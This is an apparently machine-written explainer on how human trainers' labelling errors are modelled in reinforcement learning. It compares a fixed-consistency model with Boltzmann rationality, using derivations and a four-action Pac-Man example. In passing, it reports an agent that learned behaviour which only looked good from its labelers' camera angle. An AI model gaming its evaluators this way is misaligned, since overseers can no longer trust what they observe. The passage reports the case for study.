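# Noise models of human labelers: fixed consistency rates and Boltzmann rationality

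## What a noise model of a trainer has to explain

A noise model of a human trainer is an assumption about how often a person who teaches a machine gives a wrong answer, and on which questions. Such models are used in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Engineers often cannot write down a reward that captures what they want, so they ask people to judge the program's behaviour, and people sometimes make mistakes. Even careful judges disagree. In a 2020 project on text summaries, cited in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), researchers agreed with each other in only about 73% of cases. A program that treated every judgement as correct would learn the mistakes too.

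Two noise models recur in this literature. Under the fixed-consistency model, a judgement is correct with the same probability whatever the person is judging. Under the Boltzmann model, errors are common when the options are nearly equal in value and become rare as the difference grows.

### The agent, its actions and the trainer

At each step, the learning program, or agent, is in some state and picks an action, then receives a reward and enters a new state. In the small Pac-Man game used in *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013), a state consists of Pac-Man's position on a five-by-five grid, the position and direction of one ghost, and the remaining food. The actions are moves in the four directions. The agent gains 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for clearing the board, and loses 1 point for each step and 500 for losing to the ghost.

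A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. To find a good policy, the agent needs to consider rewards beyond the next one, since a step towards a pellet may also be a step towards the ghost. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected future reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that knew all the action values could act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

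Suppose the four actions Left, Up, Right and Down have values of 10, 9.9, 6 and 0 in one state. Left is the only optimal action. The value gap, which is how far an action's value falls below the best action's, is 0.1 for Up, 4 for Right and 10 for Down. The agent does not know these values and must learn about them from the trainer, the person who watches it.

Trainers commonly give feedback as labels or comparisons. A label marks one action in one state as "right" or "wrong". A comparison is a choice of the better of two options, which may be single actions or whole stretches of behaviour. Trainers can give either kind without being good at the task, and *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) likens the trainer to a sports coach who could not match the athlete. It also describes experiments from 2017 in which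 people compared clips one to two seconds long, and feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions was enough. This saves less effort than the figure suggests, because watching two clips takes longer than pressing a button after one move.

### From feedback to belief

Say the agent goes Up and the trainer presses "right". How probable is it now that Up is the optimal action? The answer depends on how often this trainer would press "right" if Up were optimal, and how often if it were not. Each of these numbers is a likelihood, the probability of the feedback given the truth. Bayes' rule turns likelihoods into a belief:

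$$P(\text{truth} \mid \text{feedback}) = \frac{P(\text{feedback} \mid \text{truth})\; P(\text{truth})}{P(\text{feedback})}$$

P(truth) is the prior, or the belief before the feedback, and the left-hand side is the posterior, or the belief after it. If one of four actions is optimal and nothing is known about which, the prior that Up is optimal is 25%. If the trainer gives the correct label 80% of the time, the probability that Up is optimal and labeled "right" is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, and the probability that it is not optimal but still labeled "right" is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. The posterior after a "right" is therefore 0.20/(0.20 + 0.15), or about 57%. If the trainer pressed buttons at random, the posterior would stay at 25%.

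In this example the label was a mistake, since Left is better, and it moved the belief in the wrong direction. A "wrong" label on the next visit would bring the probability back to 25%. An agent that assumed a flawless trainer could not recover this way. After the first label it would be certain that Up is optimal, so the second label would have probability zero, and Bayes' rule is undefined for such an event. This is why Griffith and colleagues warn against using labels simply to prune actions from the search.

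Comparisons have the same problem. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies Bayes' rule to whole reward functions, so each choice shifts belief towards the reward functions under which that choice was likely. If the agent's designers assume perfect choices, each choice becomes a constraint that rules out every reward function ranking the chosen option below an alternative. A single mistaken choice can then rule out the true reward function.

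### The two models in one formula each

The fixed-consistency model has one parameter, the consistency C:

$$P(\text{"right"} \mid a \text{ is optimal}) = P(\text{"wrong"} \mid a \text{ is not optimal}) = C$$

In the fixed-consistency model, each label has probability C of correctly indicating whether an action is optimal, regardless of the state and action. Labels carry no information at C = 0.5 and are always correct at C = 1. Griffith and colleagues introduced the model as part of Advise, an algorithm that turns label counts into a policy.

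The Boltzmann model also has one parameter, the rationality coefficient β:

$$P(a \text{ is chosen in } s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,b))}$$

The trainer picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option wins almost every time. With only two options a and b on offer, the formula shrinks to a function of the difference between them:

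$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)))}$$

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard model for learning from preferences over language model outputs, usually with β held constant across people and questions.

The models also differ in where the error occurs. Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the right answer but the message is sometimes corrupted on its way to the agent, as when the trainer hits the wrong button. That slip is as likely on an obvious case as on a hard one, so a constant error rate makes sense. The Boltzmann model fits an account given by Kaufmann and colleagues, in which the person perceives the value of each option with some random disturbance and picks whichever looks best. A small disturbance is enough to swap Left and Up, but it would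 take a very large one to make Down look best.

### What the trainer judges, and how the error rate behaves

The two models differ in whether the trainer judges if an action is optimal or how valuable it is, and in whether the error rate stays constant or falls as the value gap widens. The literature mostly discusses these differences together, and it is easy to attribute the effects of one to the other. But a model can easily change one without changing the other.

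*B-Pref*, a set of test tasks for algorithms that learn from comparisons, has simulated trainers that show how. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, start from a perfect trainer who always prefers the stretch of behaviour with the higher total reward, and then spoil it in various ways. One variant, "Stoc", errs according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Another, "Mistake", works out the correct preference and then reverses it with probability 0.1, however lopsided the pair. Both variants compare value, and they differ only in how the errors behave. In the four-action example, with a reversal rate of 0.2 to match C = 0.8, the chance that the trainer picks the worse option looks like this:

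| Comparison | Value gap | Error with a constant rate of 0.2 | Error under the Boltzmann model, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or Up | 0.1 | 20% | 47.5% |
| Left or Right | 4 | 20% | 1.8% |
| Left or Down | 10 | 20% | 0.005% |

The two columns would agree at a gap of about 1.4. The constant rate predicts fewer errors than the Boltzmann model at smaller gaps and more errors at larger ones. Under the constant rate, an agent that sees many comparisons of Left with Right can learn only which is better, because the frequency of errors doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Under the Boltzmann model, the agent can also estimate the size of the gap from the frequency of errors.

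The reverse combination, a verdict on a single action with errors that depend on value, is just as easy to model. Jeon and colleagues treat reward and punishment as a choice between what the agent did and what the trainer had expected it to do. If the trainer expected a move worth 6, Up earns a reward about 98% of the time, Right half of the time and Down almost never. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) models "good" and "bad" labels on stretches of simulated walking in a similar way. The probability of "good" rises smoothly with the average reward and is one half when that average is zero.

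In both cases the trainer compares an action's value with a threshold and does not judge whether the action is optimal. But the errors of a trainer who does judge optimality can also depend on the gap in value. For example, if the two-option formula is applied to each action's value minus that of its best alternative, the trainer gives the label "right" to Left 52.5% of the time, to Up 47.5%, to Right 1.8% and to Down almost never. Under the fixed-consistency model, the rates are 80%, 20%, 20% and 20%.

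A designer can also combine the two kinds of error. The simulated trainers in *B-Pref* can draw a preference from the Boltzmann formula and then reverse it at a constant rate. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a similar model from 2017, in which the labeler follows the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and answers at random otherwise. Half of the random answers are correct by chance, so the error rate on even the easiest comparison is about 5%, compared with 10% when a tenth of the answers are reversed.

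What the trainer judges has caused more confusion than the error rate. Zhang and colleagues class Advise with the methods that treat feedback as reward, although Griffith and colleagues insist that a label is a statement about the policy, not a reward. An earlier survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), and a recent one, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), both correctly treat its feedback as direct policy labels. The difference matters in practice because anyone who converts "right" into reward has to decide how many points it is worth. Griffith and colleagues tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for the rival methods in their tests and found that the best size for one of them was 100 in Pac-Man and 1 in a second game.

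A third reading is that the trainer judges improvement. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cites work from 2017 in which trainers rated actions relative to the learner's current behaviour. Such a trainer would praise Right in an agent that usually goes Down, because 6 is much better than 0, but would scold the same move once the agent had learned to go Left. The fixed-consistency model treats the early praise as an error, even though it was accurate by the trainer's own standard. A wrong assumption about what the trainer judges can therefore show up in the data as noise.

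Even "value" is ambiguous, because people choose by what they believe the values are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) puts a changing estimate of value into the Boltzmann formula and assumes that the estimate approaches the truth over time. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), two simulated people want the same thing but hold different beliefs about how their world works. Each scores a short stretch of behaviour by its reward and what they expect to follow, then chooses by the Boltzmann formula. The learning algorithm recovered the shared reward function from either person's choices, even when that person's beliefs were false, because it correctly modelled what they were scoring.

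### Three tests

From here on, the four-action example uses C = 0.8, taken from the case that Griffith and colleagues call moderate, and β = 1, which is equivalent to the Boltzmann formula without a coefficient. β has meaning only relative to the units of value. Dividing all four action values by ten while keeping β at 1 reduces how often the trainer prefers Left to Right from 98% to 60%.

A noise model first has to explain how trainers judge near-ties. An agent that goes Up instead of Left loses only 0.1, and a trainer may well not see the difference. Yet under the fixed-consistency model, a trainer is exactly as likely to mistakenly say "right" for Up as for Down. If real trainers make most of their errors on close calls, the model describes them incorrectly, though this could still be harmless in practice because confusing Left with Up loses so little reward. One of Lee and colleagues'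 simulated trainers avoids the problem because it may declare two stretches of behaviour equally good when their difference in reward falls below a threshold.

If the value of Up rises to exactly 10, the state has more than one optimal action, and an accurate trainer labels both Left and Up "right". A noise model has to account for both labels without counting praise for one action as evidence against the other. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge that a state may have any number of optimal actions, but they derive their policy on the assumption that the trainer is thinking of only one. To make their experiments fit that assumption, they subtracted 10 points from the reward for each extra optimal action. The Boltzmann model needs no such adjustment because it splits the choice between Left and Up evenly.

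Systematic bias, an error that recurs on the same states or options, is harder for both models to account for. Kaufmann and colleagues mention an agent that learned behaviour which looked good only from the camera angle available to its labelers. More labels from the same angle would not have helped. When Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback, they multiply the likelihoods, which is valid only if the errors are independent given the true reward. A trainer who has misread the game and always approves of Right violates that condition. With C = 0.8, each "right" multiplies the odds that Right is optimal by four, and ten of them multiply the odds by more than a million. A constant β has the same problem because it treats every departure from the true reward as random noise, as Horter and colleagues point out. As long as C stays above 0.5, or β above 0, more of the same feedback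 makes the agent more confident in the wrong action.

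## The fixed-consistency model: from labels to a policy

Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, uses the fixed-consistency model to turn the labels an agent has received into a policy. At C = 0.8, each "right" multiplies the odds that an action is optimal by C/(1 − C) = 4, and each "wrong" divides them by 4. One form of the calculation treats each action separately, and the other assumes that every state has exactly one optimal action. The two forms can produce quite different policies from the same labels.

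### Each action on its own

Suppose the agent has gone Up several times in one state, and the trainer has labeled the move "right" u times and "wrong" v times. If Up is optimal, every "right" is correct and every "wrong" is a mistake, so these labels have probability $C^{u}(1-C)^{v}$ in any given order. If Up is not optimal, the exponents swap and the probability is $C^{v}(1-C)^{u}$. The number of possible orders multiplies both expressions and cancels. With a prior of one half, Bayes' rule gives

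$$P(\text{Up is optimal} \mid \text{labels}) = \frac{C^{u}(1-C)^{v}}{C^{u}(1-C)^{v} + C^{v}(1-C)^{u}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $C^{v}(1-C)^{v}$ leaves only the difference u − v. This is the net label count, Δ:

$$P(\text{Up is optimal} \mid \text{labels}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

At C = 0.8, the probability is 80% for a net count of 1, 94% for 2 and 98.5% for 3. For −1, −2 and −3, it is 20%, 6% and 1.5%. Ten "right" and nine "wrong" labels give the same probability as a single "right", although such an even split suggests that the trainer is guessing. This happens because the formula treats C as fixed, so disagreement among the labels does not lower it. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) lists the need to know C in advance as a major limitation of Advise and estimates C during training.

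This form assumes a prior of one half, which is easy to overlook. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, uses the same form and states explicitly that an action is good with probability 0.5 before any feedback. In a state with four actions, this means expecting two to be optimal. Because of this prior, a single "right" now raises the probability that Up is good to 80%. The same label from the same trainer raised it to only 57% in the earlier example, where the prior was 25%. For any prior p, the odds after the labels are p/(1 − p) times 4 to the power Δ.

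The formula also treats the actions as independent, so a label on Left has no effect on the probability that Up is optimal. With four actions, the prior gives equal weight to all 16 combinations of optimal and non-optimal, including the one in which no action is optimal. That combination is impossible, because some action must be the best available. If the trainer has said "wrong" once to each action, the formula gives each a 20% chance of being optimal, which implies a 41% chance that none of them is.

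### Exactly one optimal action

The second form rests on the assumption, which Griffith and colleagues make for Advise, that the trainer has only one optimal action in mind. The 16 combinations shrink to four. If Left is the optimal action, a "right" for Left is correct and a "right" for anything else is a mistake. The probability of all the labels in the state is therefore a product of one factor for Left and one for each other action. In terms of net counts, the probability that action a is the optimal one is

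$$\pi_F(s,a) \propto C^{\Delta_{a}}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a} \Delta_{j}}$$

where $\pi_F$ is the feedback policy and the sum runs over the other actions. The expression has to be scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Before any labels arrive, for instance, it equals 1 for every action.

The scaling also makes the formula simpler. Dividing by $(1-C)^{\sum_j \Delta_j}$, which is the same for every action, leaves $C^{\Delta_a}(1-C)^{-\Delta_a}$. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodgríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy this way. It is the ratio C/(1 − C) raised to the power of the net count, so

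$$\pi_F(s,a) = \frac{\exp(w\,\Delta_a)}{\sum_b \exp(w\,\Delta_b)}, \qquad w = \ln\frac{C}{1-C}$$

This is a softmax in net label count, with weight w per label. At C = 0.8, w is ln 4, or about 1.39. At C = 0.5, w is zero, so the labels have no effect.

The table applies both forms to the same labels at C = 0.8, in a state with four actions.

| Labels so far | Each action on its own | Exactly one optimal action |
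|---|---|---|
| One "right" for Up | Up 80%, the others 50% each | Up 57%, the others 14% each |
| One "wrong" for Down | Down 20%, the others 50% each | Down 8%, the others 31% each |
| One "right" for every action | 80% each | 25% each |
| Net count of 5 for Left and 10 for Up | both above 99.9%, the others 50% each | Up 99.9%, Left 0.1%, the others almost 0 |

In the right-hand column, praise for one action lowers the probability of the others. Griffith and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that they made this assumption because a label carries more information if it is also evidence about the other actions. But the assumption also discards information. If the trainer approves of every action equally, as in the third row, the labels cancel and the agent is back at 25% for each action.

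The paper's two formulas are compatible. Both treat the trainer's mistakes on Left as independent of the mistakes on Up. The second adds the condition that only one action can be optimal in the state, so labels on one action also affect the probability that another is optimal. One reviewer saw a contradiction because the paper introduces the first formula by saying that labels on other actions don't matter.

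*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* presents the first formula as the Advise policy, although Griffith and colleagues define the policy by the second. The first is not yet a policy, because its values for four unlabeled actions add up to two. If the agent divides each value by the total, one "right" for Up gives that action a probability of 35%, instead of the 57% it has under the second formula. The effect of approval also levels off quickly, because an unlabeled action starts at 50% and its value cannot exceed 100%. Approval can therefore at most double an action's weight relative to an unlabeled action, while disapproval can shrink it almost to nothing.

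### Counts are not values

The feedback policy has the same form as the Boltzmann model, with w in place of β and Δ in place of Q. But the Boltzmann model describes how a trainer behaves, while the feedback policy describes what an agent believes after the trainer has given labels. The exponents also differ, because Q is an action's value and Δ is a net count of labels. After ten labels on each action from a trainer with C = 0.8, the expected net count is +6 for Left and −6 for every other action, including both Up, worth 9.9, and Down, worth 0.

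Under this model, non-optimal actions have different expected net counts only because the agent has tried some more often than others. If the trainer has labeled Right ten times and Down five times, the expected counts are −6 and −3, so the feedback policy favours Down over Right by 64 to 1, although Right is worth 6 points more. This preference does little harm while Left is far ahead of both, but it would be a serious mistake to read the net counts as a ranking of the actions by value.

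The reviewer who saw a contradiction between the two formulas also objected that computing Δ turns labels into values after all. Griffith and colleagues replied, correctly as far as the formula goes, that Δ is a value only in the sense that it sets how likely the agent is to take an action, and that it is not a utility and never enters the action values the agent learns from reward.

### Combining labels with reward

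An agent that uses Advise also learns from the reward it collects. Griffith and colleagues pair Advise with an algorithm from Dearden, Friedman and Russell, in *Bayesian Q-learning*. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a single running estimate of each action value, whereas the Bayesian version keeps a probability distribution for each, which narrows as experience accumulates. To find out how likely each action is to be the best, the agent draws one value at random from every action's distribution, notes which action came out highest, and repeats. The share of draws that an action wins is its probability under the reward policy, $\pi_R$. The agent then multiplies the two policies and rescales:

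$$\pi(s,a) \propto \pi_R(s,a) \times \pi_F(s,a)$$

Suppose that experience so far gives Left 30%, Up 40%, Right 20% and Down 10%, and that the trainer has labeled Left "right" once. The label multiplies Left's share by four. After rescaling so that the shares sum to 100%, Left has 63%, Up 21%, Right 11% and Down 5%.

For the multiplication, Griffith and colleagues cite a technical note from astronomy. Bailer-Jones and Smith (2011), in *Combining probabilities*, ask how to merge two classifiers, one of which might judge whether an object is a star or a quasar from its spectrum and the other from its brightness. Their answer for two sources of data, A and B, is

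$$P(\text{truth} \mid A, B) \propto \frac{P(\text{truth} \mid A)\; P(\text{truth} \mid B)}{P(\text{truth})}$$

Each posterior already includes the prior, so multiplying the posteriors without dividing by the prior would count it twice. If every action has the same prior, the division changes nothing after rescaling, so Advise omits it. The division is needed if the agent starts out favoring one action. Erskine and colleagues include the uniform prior explicitly in their version.

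The rule also requires conditional independence, meaning that once the optimal action is known, the rewards give no further information about the labels. A constant C guarantees this, because the chance of a mistaken label is then the same whatever the rewards are. The condition fails if the trainer errs mostly on close calls. If the rewards showed that Left and Up were nearly equal, the agent should trust the labels on them less, but a plain product cannot make that adjustment.

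Another reviewer complained that multiplication gives both policies equal weight, even if one is unreliable. Griffith and colleagues answered that each policy carries its own uncertainty. When C is close to one half, the feedback policy is nearly flat, so the product is nearly identical to the reward policy. At C = 0.55, a net label multiplies the odds by only 1.22, so it takes about seven to match one at C = 0.8.

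Neither policy depends on how much is at stake. Dearden and colleagues identify this as a drawback of choosing actions by their probability of being best, and the feedback policy shares it. In the example above, the agent loses an average of 0.02 points per visit by choosing Up 21% of the time, and about 0.5 by choosing Down 5% of the time.

Cederborg and colleagues use the same multiplication with a different reward policy. Their agent runs ordinary Q-learning and picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ is 1.5. This rule is for exploring and doesn't give the probability that an action is the best, so the argument from *Combining probabilities* no longer strictly applies. If such an agent used the one-optimum form, the product would be proportional to exp(Q/τ + wΔ). At C = 0.8, each net label would have the same effect as adding 1.39 × 1.5, or about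 2.1 points, to the estimated action value. The number of points per label depends on τ, which sets how much the agent explores.

### What the derivation assumes about the trainer

The constant error rate follows from assuming that the trainer knows the answer and that a channel sometimes corrupts it. Griffith and colleagues add in a footnote that consistency differs from confidence. A trainer can be certain of every judgment and still have a C of 0.8.

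He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, doubt that trainers always know whether an action is right. In Texas hold'em poker, an inferior play sometimes wins more than the best one would have, and a trainer who sees it win may well approve, so the label depends on luck. Such errors could still average out over many hands, but their rate would depend on how often the inferior play wins, so no single value of C would describe them all.

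Advise also treats each label as a comment on the action the agent has just taken. A reviewer of the paper by Griffith and colleagues pointed out that people's reaction times vary, so praise may arrive after the agent has made another move. The reviewer thought this might count in favour of Advise, since it allows for inconsistent labels. But a late label is wrong exactly when the next move deserves the opposite verdict, so the effective error rate would be high where good and bad moves alternate and low where the agent makes a run of good ones.

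Advise makes no assumption about how often the trainer gives labels, so it does not count silence as evidence for or against an action. If a trainer stayed silent when satisfied and pressed "wrong" otherwise, good actions would have a net count near zero. The agent would still find them with the one-optimum form, because the count of every other action would fall.

Finally, multiplying the likelihoods requires each label's error to be independent of the others. Griffith and colleagues need this independence to argue that an agent with enough time will learn the optimal policy from labels alone, provided that the trainer sometimes gives feedback and C is not exactly 0.5. At C = 0.8, each label on Left adds 0.6 to Left's expected net count, and each label on any other action subtracts 0.6 from that action's expected net count, so chance fluctuations eventually become small in comparison. The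 argument also covers a C below 0.5 if the agent knows C, because w is then negative and a "right" counts against the action. It does not cover a trainer who misjudges the same move every time, a possibility that Cederborg and colleagues concede in a footnote.

### Near-ties

Since the fixed-consistency model expects a mistaken "right" for Up 20% of the time, the same as for Down, close calls are cheap to settle. Take the version of the model for comparisons, in which the trainer picks the better of two options with probability 0.8. A single comparison has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and the expected share of correct answers lies 0.3 above an even split. The number of comparisons needed for one-sided 95% confidence is roughly

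$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.4}{0.3}\right)^2 \approx 4.8$$

This is an approximation, and the majority in a set of five comparisons is correct 94% of the time. The calculation doesn't use the value gap, so about five comparisons would settle Left against Down, Left against Up, or Left against an action worth 9.9999. Labels are equally efficient, since a "right" for Left and a "wrong" for Up each shift the odds between Left and Up by a factor of four.

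No human trainer could tell 10 from 9.9999 at that rate. An agent might assume C = 0.8 anyway and learn from the value-dependent trainer in the previous section, who says "right" to Left 52.5% of the time and to Up 47.5%. After 20 labels on each action, Up has the higher net count in about 32% of cases. Because both actions have the same number of labels, their net counts differ by at least 2 if they differ at all, so in each of those cases the feedback policy favours Up by at least 16 to 1. The agent is badly overconfident, but it loses only 0.1 per visit by going Up.

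The agent can lose more points in obvious cases. If this trainer has said "wrong" to Down once, and the agent has no other information, Advise still sends it Down 8% of the time. The agent then loses an average of 0.77 points per visit, nearly eight times what it would lose by always going Up. A trainer who almost never approves of a disaster is more reliable on disasters than a C of 0.8 implies, and an agent that accounted for this could avoid Down sooner. Because Advise assumes a single error rate, it gives labels too much weight on close calls and too little when the stakes are high.

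He and colleagues object that earlier models treat all non-optimal actions alike, and they propose a trainer whose approval fades with distance from the preferred action. If the preferred action is λ, the probability of positive feedback on action a is

$$P(\text{positive} \mid a) = \mu_{+}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\lambda)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\mu_{+}$ is the highest probability of praise and σ sets how quickly approval fades. Negative feedback becomes more likely with distance, and silence takes up the remaining probability. With σ = 1, an action one step from the best receives praise 61% as often as the best action does, and an action three steps away 1% as often. The formula suits their main test, in which a virtual dog runs to one of six points along an edge to catch a rat. It measures distance between actions and not differences in value, however, and Pac-Man's four directions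 have no such order. A move next to the best one could still lead straight into the ghost.

Zhang and colleagues describe Advise as taking human error into account only "coarsely". This does an agent little harm when options are nearly equally good, but under this model the agent cannot learn from the labels how much better one option is than another.

### Several optimal actions

Now let Up be worth 10, the same as Left. A trainer with C = 0.8 who judges each move separately says "right" to each 80% of the time. The form that treats each action separately handles this well. After four "right" labels and one "wrong" label on each action, it gives both a 98.5% chance of being optimal, and more labels push both towards 100%.

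The one-optimum form cannot represent both actions as optimal, so it divides the probability between them. Each gets about half if their net counts are equal, but after ten labels on each action, the chance of a tie is only 22%. Otherwise the counts differ by at least 2, and the feedback policy favours one action by at least 16 to 1. After a hundred labels on each, the chance of a lead this large is 93%. More labels therefore make the agent more certain that only one of the two equally good actions is optimal, and the trainer's random errors determine which one.

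The agent's own behaviour can then widen Left's accidental early lead, because the trainer labels only what the agent does. The lead makes the agent go Left more often, and each new label on Left adds 0.6 to its expected count. If the agent has gone Left 20 times and Up five times, the expected counts are 12 and 3, which give odds of about 262,000 to 1 in favour of Left.

This usually loses no reward, since an agent that always goes Left does as well as one that alternates. Griffith and colleagues made a similar point when a reviewer found the assumption too strong and asked what happens if the trainer wavers between two optimal actions. They replied that labeling both as optimal still makes them more likely than the non-optimal actions in the end, only more slowly. They also said that Advise could use either form, and that they had assumed a person would choose one of several optimal actions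 far more often than the rest. That last assumption is plausible for someone who demonstrates a task, but less so for a trainer who gives labels, because the agent chooses the action and the trainer only judges whether it was good.

Ties can reduce the agent's reward while it is still learning. Two tied actions are equally good only if the agent acts optimally afterwards. If Left leads through a corridor the agent has practised and Up through one it hasn't, getting more praise for Up by chance can send the agent along the route where it still makes mistakes. Getting more praise for Left by chance can also reduce reward if conditions change. If a wall later blocks Left, for example, the agent must first overcome a strong, unfounded belief that Up is wrong.

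The false belief does more damage when the agent also uses it to estimate the trainer's consistency. Suppose the agent believes that Left is the only optimal action and checks the trainer's labels against that belief, with equal numbers of labels on all four actions. The labels on Left, Right and Down agree with it 80% of the time, but those on Up agree only 20% of the time, because the agent counts every correct "right" for Up as a mistake. If the agent adopted the average, 65%, as its new C, it would multiply the odds by 1.9 per net label instead of 4 in every state, and so learn more slowly even though the trainer's actual consistency is still 80%. Erskine and colleagues infer C and the optimal actions together and also allow only one optimal action per state, so their method may be open to this error in tasks with many ties.

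A simulated trainer can also create this problem. Cederborg and colleagues built one from a single winning Pac-Man policy, and it labeled a move "good" only if that policy would have made it. They found that it labeled some moves "bad" even though they were part of another way to win. Even the form of the model that allows several optimal actions fails here, because the trainer consistently marks one of them as wrong.

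Griffith and colleagues removed the ties from their games by putting a 10-point penalty on each extra optimal action. The best possible score stays the same because one optimal action carries no penalty. In Pac-Man, 10 points is the value of one food pellet, which is small next to the 500 for winning. In the four-action example, the same penalty would lower Up from 10 to 0 and make it as bad as Down. The one-optimum assumption would then be true, and a "wrong" for Up would be a correct label. But the experimenters altered the reward to suit Advise, a method meant to leave the reward alone, and their tests could not show how it behaves when two actions are equally good.

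## The Boltzmann model: from choices to values

Under the Boltzmann model, an agent that sees enough of a trainer's choices can infer the values of the actions from how often the trainer chooses each one. If Left is worth 10, Up 9.9, Right 6 and Down 0, the model predicts at β = 1 that the trainer will choose Left 52% of the time, Up 47%, Right 1%, and Down about once in 42,000 choices. How much the agent should trust the values it infers depends on why the formula is a softmax.

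### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same regardless of which other options are available. McFadden (1976) calls this axiom "independence from irrelevant alternatives" in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of choice models in economics. Under this axiom, if a trainer picks Left 55 times as often as Right when only those two are available, the ratio is still 55 to 1 when Up and Down are added.

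The axiom nearly produces the formula by itself. Take any option as a yardstick, say Right, and let v(a) be the odds of choosing a against Right. In a set that contains a, b and Right, the probability of a is v(a) times that of Right, and the probability of b is v(b) times that of Right. The odds of a against b are therefore v(a)/v(b), and by the axiom they are the same in every other set. Since the probabilities must add up to one,

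$$P(a) = \frac{v(a)}{\sum_b v(b)}$$

This argument works only if every option has some chance of being chosen, because the odds would otherwise be zero or infinite.

The axiom leaves open how v depends on value. For example, setting v equal to the action value would satisfy it, and the trainer would choose Left, Up and Right 39%, 38% and 23% of the time. The exponential comes from a further requirement, that only differences in value matter. If adding the same number of points to every action never changes the trainer's choice probabilities, the addition must multiply every v by the same factor. The only increasing functions with this property are the exponentials, v = exp(βQ), up to a constant factor that cancels. The requirement is reasonable for actions in one state, since a bonus the agent receives whatever it does shouldn't affect which action the trainer prefers.

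### Errors in perceived value

The softmax also follows from the account in which the trainer slightly misperceives each option's value and picks whichever looks best. McFadden traces this idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 modeled people's judgments of stimuli with normally distributed errors. Economists call it a random utility model. In the notation used here, the trainer picks the action with the highest

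$$U(a) = \beta\,Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$$

where ε(a) is a separate random error for each action. The softmax results if the errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, which has a single peak and a longer tail on the high side. The probability that a Gumbel error is below z is $\exp(-e^{-z})$.

A textbook, *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), sets out the proof. Suppose the error on Left happens to be z. Left wins if the error on every other action b is less than z plus β times Left's advantage over b. The errors are independent, so the probability of this is a product of Gumbel probabilities. Averaging over all possible values of z gives

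$$P(\text{Left}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp(-S e^{-z})\, e^{-z}\, dz, \qquad S = \sum_b \exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,b) - Q(s,\text{Left}))\big)$$

The substitution $t = e^{-z}$ turns the integral into $\int_0^\infty e^{-St}\,dt = 1/S$, which is the softmax. In the example, S is 1 + 0.905 + 0.018 + 0.00005, or about 1.923, so Left's share is 52%.

In this derivation, β determines the size of the trainer's errors. Dividing U by β puts the error in points, with a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. At β = 1, the trainer typically misjudges each action by about a point.

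Researchers use the Gumbel distribution more for mathematical convenience than because they have found that people's errors follow it. McFadden notes that among independent errors with a common distribution, only Gumbel errors (he calls them Weibull) give the form that Luce's axiom requires. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020), which uses human choices to explore sets of stimuli, adopts Gumbel errors because they approximate Gaussian noise and are easier to handle mathematically. Gaussian errors are at least as plausible, but they yield no simple formula for three or more options, and in 1976 McFadden considered the computation impractical for more than four options.

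The error can also come from differences between people. McFadden points out that a single person with wavering preferences is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but differing preferences, from which an experimenter draws one at a time. If 52.5% of comparisons favour Left over Up, every trainer may waver, or 52.5% of trainers may firmly prefer Left. Asking a wavering trainer more times would eventually show that Left is better, but a trainer who firmly prefers Up would keep choosing Up.

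### Two options at a time

When only two options are on offer, the trainer's choice depends on the difference between their errors. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows the logistic distribution, which gives the two-option formula introduced earlier:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - Q(s,b))\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons.

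The odds multiply along a chain. At β = 1, Left beats Up at odds of 1.1 to 1 and Up beats Right at 49 to 1, so Left must beat Right at about 55 to 1. An agent can therefore learn how Left compares with Right without showing the trainer that pair. However, the model requires every option to have a value on a single scale. A trainer who tends to prefer Left to Up, Up to Right and Right to Left doesn't fit it at any β. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) describes an alternative in which the program learns a function of both options at once, which allows circular preferences. Such a program has to learn from data that preferences are mostly consistent, and this takes many comparisons.

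### From demonstrations to reward functions

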